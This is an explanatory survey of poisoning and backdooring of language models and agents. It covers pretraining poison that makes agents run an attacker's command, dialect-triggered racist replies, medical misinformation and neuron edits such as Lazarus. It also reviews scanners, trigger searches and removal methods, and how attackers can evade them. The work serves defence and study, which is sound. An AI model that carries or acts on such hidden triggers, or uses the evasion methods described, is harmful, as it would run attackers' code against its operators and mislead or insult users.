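Poisoning is more dangerous when the model is an agent, which can edit files and run commands as well as write text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a command that would download and start a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned, then applied three stages of clean post-training.

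They used two types of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that can occur naturally in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the training. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, after all the post-training:

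| Weights | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The success rate per attempt may be much lower than the reported rate, as in the toxicity tests that allowed 25 attempts. For the largest model, a reported rate of 92.7 per cent implies an average of at least about 8 per cent per attempt, and a rate of 10.5 per cent implies at least about 0.35 per cent. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger. The poisoned models also scored as well as clean models on tests of ability.

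According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic researchers had already found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted backdoors. Hu and colleagues add that poisoned documents can enter during pretraining, where any member of the public might plant them. The most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing rather than conversations with an agent, which makes them harder for a filter to detect.

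Post-training removed a preference for Boeing but not a malicious command, and larger models kept less of the preference and more of the command. A likely explanation is that ordinary post-training contains many balanced answers that counteract a general bias, but nothing about what to do when a particular trigger appears. The studies also used different models and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

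No one yet knows whether a constant number of documents could also plant a behaviour this complex. The smallest dose that Hu and colleagues tested was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the data. That is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than reliably produced gibberish in a model three times as large. With the rare trigger, this dose led to the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, again counting any success in 32. Twenty times as much poison gave 0.8 per cent, and 200 times as much gave 20.0 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the drop from 1.4 to 0.8 per cent is probably chance.

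Teaching a model to produce a command reliably therefore seems to take far more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish, perhaps hundreds of thousands of documents. But the command also had to survive post-training, and the gibberish did not have to, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the behaviour and how much from the later training. All the agents also learned from the same amount of text, so they do not test the constant-number result. That would require keeping the poison fixed while increasing the clean text, as Souly and colleagues did. The agents' payload was also a fixed command that the model could memorise. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison could teach an agent to write a different hidden flaw into each program it works on.

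### Poison that insults or misinforms

An attacker could also use poison to make a model more prejudiced. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, trained small Llama models on ordinary questions and answers mixed with a few poisoned examples. In these, a prompt in African American English led to an answer that expressed a racist stereotype. The researchers then gave each model prompts in both dialects and scored its replies with a toxicity classifier. Some of the scores were:

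| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1 billion weights: African American English | 1 billion weights: standard English | 3 billion weights: African American English | 3 billion weights: standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

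In every test of these two models, the replies to African American English scored as more toxic, so the dialect worked as a trigger that many people would set off by writing as they normally do. The size of the effect is much less certain. Adding clean examples to the same 200 poisoned ones nearly tripled the smaller model's score and almost eliminated the larger model's. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the last row shows the opposite. They suggest that a complex interaction between the model's size and the poison may explain this. Chance seems at least as likely, and repeated runs would help settle the question.

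When the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for stereotypes, it found them in replies that the toxicity classifier had scored as mild. In response to hostile prompts that the original models had refused, the poisoned models also produced racial slurs that did not appear in the poisoned training examples. As with the models that gave hostile replies after training on insecure code, a narrow set of bad examples had weakened the models' safeguards more broadly.

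Medical misinformation needs no trigger, because a patient may receive the false answer just by asking about the subject. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team were concerned that medical models learn from unverified web text. Their study (Alber et al.) appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. TechSpot reports that the team used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical falsehoods and put them into The Pile, a public collection of training text. Models trained on higher doses of the false text also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects it did not cover.

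According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This dose, 0.001 per cent of the data, is of the same order as the 250 documents. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, adds that the model's results on standard language tests did not change, so a hospital that relied on such tests would not have noticed the poisoning. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers contained errors at this dose, but clean models make medical errors too, so this figure alone does not measure the effect of the poison.

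The attack was a simulation, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. No patient relied on the poisoned models. The increase was also modest, although even a small increase in a widely used assistant could affect many people.

### Tampered copies of shared models

Somebody who can alter a model's weights can poison it without planting data on the web. In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated this by editing an open model called GPT-J so that it gave a false but harmless answer about the first person on the Moon and otherwise behaved almost as before. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The attack relied on people not checking where their copy came from, as did the substituted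 networks that BadNets had warned about.

The same approach works for medicine. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model still did well on other biomedical tasks.

Lazarus, a newer method from Microsoft, needs even smaller changes. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers edited fewer than ten neurons that were normally almost inactive. When a trigger appeared, the edited neurons made the agent output an attacker's command, which it would run with its existing permissions. The method requires no training, and the agent passed standard safety tests. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*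 (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can find such edits.

To use Lazarus, an attacker must first be able to change the stored weights, for example through a stolen account. This exposes companies that build their own models as well as those that download them. An intruder with that much access could do a great deal of damage without touching the model, but a backdoor may remain after the company has discovered the break-in and changed its passwords. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique.

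Two days after announcing Lazarus, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how attackers can use poisoned data sets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) to hijack coding agents during post-training and get them to run the attacker's code. Developers commonly download data sets and checkpoints from strangers, so this route requires less access than breaking into a company's storage.

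Security companies have found malicious uploads on Hugging Face. Most of the published cases involve malware in the model file, so they are evidence that criminals use the site, but not that criminals have poisoned the models' behaviour.

### Outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for signs that somebody had bought expired web addresses to poison the collections. They found one suspicious address, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. The search covered one method of poisoning and ended in 2022. Since backdoors stay hidden and companies may keep quiet about them, the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a more visible attack.

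The best-documented sabotage of AI training came from an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company said the incident had not affected its commercial products, and the only confirmed harm was to its own research.

A better-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspected they were really aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. It had tested them with 15 claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed a claim was true or asked for an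 article based on it.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put a different set of questions to four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. The references appeared mostly in answers to obscure questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. On this view, the chatbots cited Pravda because better sources were scarce, not because anybody had successfully manipulated them.

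The reply's explanation fits the evidence better. NewsGuard's figure shows what can happen when someone asks about a claim the network has promoted, but it does not estimate how often ordinary users encounter one. Neither study establishes that the network altered any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot retrieved the page while answering. To detect poisoning, researchers would have to turn off search and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing. If missing information is the main problem, more reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help, but cleaning the training data would not stop a chatbot from finding the same page through search.

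Other people openly try to poison models. In January 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that alters an artist's pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. In their experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a leading open generator's response to a chosen subject. Many artists downloaded the program, but no company has confirmed that it damaged a commercial generator. In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to feed corrupted material to AI crawlers. The group regards AI itself as a threat and wants to damage it.

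Nightshade's creators want unlicensed pictures to cost companies more to use than licensed ones. An artist who cannot afford a lawsuit has few other ways to object, and a developer who asks permission can get clean copies. But a university or charity may also download poisoned pictures from public websites, and the people who later use its model had no part in the dispute. This objection is much stronger against Poison Fountain, because corrupted text or code could end up in an assistant that somebody relies on for medical advice or working software, and no payment or licence would satisfy the people who put it there.

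## Detecting and limiting poison in large language models, from 2024

The usual tests of a language model, such as exam questions and programming tasks, reveal little about a backdoor because they do not contain its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared backdoored models with models given the same training without the poison. Average accuracy on four standard tests differed by no more than about 2.5 per cent. Scores on one of them, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 per cent, so Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts. But, as with the stop-sign networks, a customer usually has no clean copy for comparison.

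Guessing triggers is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases and more than 10²² five-token ones. Defenders need other evidence, and the kind they can get depends on whether they have access to the training data, only the weights, or only the running system.

### Searching the training data

The organisation that trains a model has the most options. It can take text from publishers it knows, record where each document came from, and store a hash of every version of the data set. As with the image collections, hashes do not reveal poison that was in the data from the start. A reputable source is not necessarily safe either, since strangers can comment on its pages.

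Screening software can then remove duplicates and flag odd documents, which catches crude poison such as a thousand copies of one page or long runs of random characters. An attacker can evade this screening by varying the wording, and the poison that worked best on agents read like ordinary technical writing.

Suppose that a training set has a billion clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted the gibberish backdoor. An excellent screen catches 99 per cent of the poison and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the clean documents:

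poisoned documents flagged = 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

clean documents flagged = 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000

About one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A reviewer reading one a minute would need more than 16,000 hours, or over eight years of full-time work, to get through them all, and would also have to recognise the poison on sight.

The developer could instead delete all the flagged documents unread. This would lose 0.1 per cent of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. The false alarms are therefore tolerable for a developer who only wants a clean model, but not for one who wants to know whether an attack took place. The 99 per cent detection rate is the more doubtful figure, because nobody can measure how well a screen catches an unknown kind of poison. A screen that caught half of 500 poisoned documents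 would leave 250. Deleting whatever looks unusual may also remove text in minority dialects, as the toxicity filters did.

Some methods trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. In principle, the influence of an example on an answer is

influence = log(probability of the answer after training on everything ÷ its probability after training without that example)

Calculating each training document's influence on an answer exactly would mean retraining the model once for every document, so researchers use approximations. Redundant poison is hard to trace this way because removing one of 250 poisoned documents leaves 249 that can have nearly the same effect. Tracing also has to start from a bad answer, which the defender of a backdoored model usually doesn't have. A defender who knows the trigger may be able to find most of the poison with an ordinary text search of the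 data.

Other methods can work without an example of a bad answer, but they require access to the suspect data, as spectral signatures did for images. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a 2021 method that sets aside the examples a model learns unusually quickly during training, then trains the model to unlearn their link to the attacker's answer. Even an auditor inside the company may be unable to use such methods because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, the attacker might have deleted the poisoned data afterwards.

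### Microsoft's scanner

Anyone who downloads an open model gets its weights but rarely its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presented a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model files, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poison especially well.

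The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue the text, repeating this with 510 different text-generation settings. Backdoored models often wrote out complete examples from the data that had poisoned them, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. This reduces a search too large to carry out to a manageable list of candidates.

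The scanner next puts each candidate in front of some ordinary prompts and measures three effects. One is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. Another is on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

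H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one has a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, it is 0.08 bits. A trigger that always leads to the same reply lowers the entropy sharply. The third effect is that the model's normal answer becomes improbable. In simplified form, each candidate's score is

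score = γ × attention from prompt to candidate + δ × entropy + ζ × log(probability of the normal answer)

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries them out. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of security flaws in the code that the model writes.

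The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of a trigger, or a variation on it, can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. When Hughes and colleagues used references to Joe Biden as a trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, in up to 97 per cent of attempts. This helps the defender, but it also makes users more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

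The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5 per cent of the time. On a public site with many thousands of models, that rate would produce so many false alarms that the real cases would be hard to find.

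Microsoft advises customers to use the scanner as one defence among several. It cannot examine a model that a customer only rents, it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and it may miss backdoors that developers insert to identify their own models. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set), not pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

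A later experiment casts doubt on the scanner's first step when the trigger is a subject or tone instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with it. The experiment used a single setting of the text generator and did not run the rest of the scanner, so it suggests a weakness with that kind of trigger but does not fully test the method.

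### Finding a trigger that is already on the list

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for comparing detection methods. Depending on the backdoor, the models stop refusing harmful requests, turn negative, label dangerous messages as safe, or disparage a particular person. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or clean copy of the model.

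They tried three searches based on gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output. Each search adjusted a string of tokens step by step to make the model misbehave. Neural Cleanse had used a similar idea to reconstruct image triggers, but words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually. None of the searches found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

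A simple look-up did much better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list. The experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but a real defender has to think of trying it. Llama 3.1, one of the models in the collection, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time. If the trigger were a single token, a defender could test the whole vocabulary by generating some 19 million short answers. If it were two tokens, there would be 16 billion combinations to test, each with its own set of prompts. No list of tokens would directly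 reveal a trigger that consists of a writing style.

Even a high rank was sometimes uninformative. On one poisoned model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens also produced the attacker's label. Hughes and colleagues reasonably regard a model so easily misled as suspicious in itself. They could separate most jailbreaks from planted triggers by measuring how much each candidate weakened the link between the model's weights and its normal behaviour, but this too requires a list of candidates.

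Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as a date in the future. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Many companies take a public model and fine-tune it. If an auditor has the weights from before and after, he can look for what the fine-tuning changed:

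Δ*W* = *W*(after) − *W*(before) = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The right-hand side splits the change into parts, largest first. Each *v* is a pattern of internal activity that the changed weights respond to, *u* is the direction they then push the model, and σ is the strength of the push. Software can translate *u* into a list of the words it makes more likely. If the training taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of that list.

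Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several versions of this idea on backdoored copies of a model with 4 billion weights. The best version listed a telltale word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. An auditor could not expect to do as well, because he would not know in advance which word to look for, as the researchers did. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and found that two apparent detections were ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

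Petrowitsch and colleagues examined two ways an attacker can evade detection, and no single method they tested withstood both. Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on everyday text fail if the attacker trains the poisoned model to match the original whenever the trigger is absent. Comparing weights still works in that case, but fails if the attacker reorders the network's internal units along with their connections. The model then computes exactly what it did before, while its weights appear to have changed everywhere.

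### Removing a backdoor

Kim and colleagues tested the obvious remedy for a suspect model, further training on clean examples. They used two models, each with six different backdoors that had worked at least 99 per cent of the time on average. The training removed some backdoors but barely weakened others, and the average attack success rate was still 69 per cent for one model and 65 per cent for the other.

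Their own method, NEEDLE, requires no training but does require the trigger. They compare the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger to get a direction for the backdoor, *b*, which they scale to length 1. The simplest edit changes the weights *W* of a layer to

*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

so that the layer can no longer add anything along that direction. This resembles the edit that neutralised race in hiring models, except that it changes the weights permanently.

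The simple edit also weakens the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the direction for the backdoor overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse them. In one test it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.5 per cent but raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. The full method protects four refusal directions while it removes the backdoor. In the same test, the backdoor then worked 3 per cent of the time and harmful answers rose by about 6 points. Over all six backdoors, the average success rate fell to 1.7 per cent in one model and 5 per cent in the other. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, because it is designed to preserve refusals. One of these still worked 15.5 per cent of the time, whereas further training on prompts that contained the trigger and had normal answers reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent.

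Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied how a defender might remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a chosen trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor will disappear too. In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's planted behaviour. After the model was trained to ignore the defender's trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

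This is encouraging for a company that cannot identify a trigger, but the company could not tell from its own tests whether removal had failed on its model. When the attacker planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's internal activity after its behaviour returned to normal, and nobody has shown whether later training could make the trigger work again.

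A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Some methods try to remove a backdoor by training the model to stop giving the attacker's answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain that in a text classifier, the trigger may then produce a different wrong answer. For example, a trigger that made a classifier label every news article "sport" might now make it label them all "business". The attack success rate would be zero, because the attacker wanted "sport", but the trigger would still control the result. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger, which again requires knowing or reconstructing the trigger.

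Pruning, which had shown some promise on image networks, is less reliable on language models. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half the attention components of models with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that turned answers negative were harder to remove. After the researchers deleted 90 per cent of the weights or components, these backdoors worked more often than before, although the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

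### When only the running system is available

A customer who rents a model can send it messages and read the replies. If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the customer may also be able to query the original. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this access to look for poisoning triggered by a whole task. For example, one of the paper's models mentioned Guatemala in 87 per cent of the short verses it wrote.

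The method gives the fine-tuned model and the original prompts from 141 tasks and finds the three tasks on which the models' predictions differ most. It then searches the answers for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's replies and never appear in the original's. It identified the poisoned task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the poison affected at least 60 per cent of answers. It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. The method depends on the poisoned task being on its list. When the researchers removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

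Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, looked for backdoors without using the original model. They started with an ordinary request, such as asking for a joke, and fed each reply back to the model as its next message, up to ten times. The conversation tended to drift towards the fine-tuning data and sometimes reached a trigger. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, but in only 23 of 120 conversations. Repeating the same prompt worked once in 120 attempts. The backdoors produced easily recognisable strings, so subtler behaviour would be harder to spot. Anyone testing an agent this way should first disconnect it from real files and accounts, because a successful test sets off the attack.

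Since any of these tests can miss a backdoor, an operator also has to limit the damage one could do. Ordinary security practice offers three precautions, none of which depends on knowing the trigger. The first is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. The furniture retailer's chatbot might be able to read the current customer's order but not the whole customer database. An agent that cannot download and start programs cannot carry out the planted command from the pretraining experiments. The operator can also require staff to approve risky actions, such as a large refund or a password change. Finally, it can keep earlier versions of the model so that it can quickly return to one from before the poisoning.

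These precautions also have gaps. Staff who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Limits on actions do little against a model that only gives bad advice or insults certain customers. But an operator that keeps records of prompts and actions may find the trigger after one successful attack. The operator could then search the training data for that trigger, if it has the data, or use a targeted method such as NEEDLE on the weights.

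### What the standards ask for

In NIST's voluntary guidance on attacks against AI, Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking downloaded data against published hashes, but warn that poison in a very large training set may be hard to find.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on pretrained components, which it calls model poisoning. Providers of systems that keep learning after deployment must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Like the Act's rule on training data, Article 15 will not apply to hiring software until December 2027.

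The Article does not prescribe a scanner or set a detection rate, which is sensible while the methods are changing quickly. A provider cannot prove that its model has no backdoor, but it can document where its data and weights came from, which tests it ran and what the system is unable to do. A regulator would probably learn more from those records than from a scan that found no backdoor.

### Poison made by the people who test for it

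Nearly all the test results for these defences come from models that the researchers poisoned themselves. This is true of ToxScreen, the work on comparing models, NEEDLE and the other removal experiments, and both tests on running systems. Many of the researchers copied published attacks, which makes the results easier to compare but means the same few triggers recur. Microsoft's scanner is a partial exception, since 2 of its 47 backdoored models came from Hugging Face. Both had the same trigger as most of the models Microsoft poisoned.

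There is some evidence that scanners do worse when other researchers test them. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, did very well on 153 models in its developers' tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran it on their own models, it found between 43 and 92 per cent of the backdoors in the three model families for which it finished within a day. ICLScan, which had been almost perfect in its developers' tests, found between none and two thirds, depending on the family. The Microsoft team had an interest in the comparison because it has its own scanner, which no rival has yet tested in the same way.

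Outside competitions are a fairer test. According to Hasan and Hossain, BAIT won one round of TrojAI, a US government programme that gives contestants models to examine. The trading firm Jane Street has also run a public contest with backdoors hidden in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes entering with a friend. They had the full weights and could inspect the models' internal activity. They first had an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, but this did not quite work.
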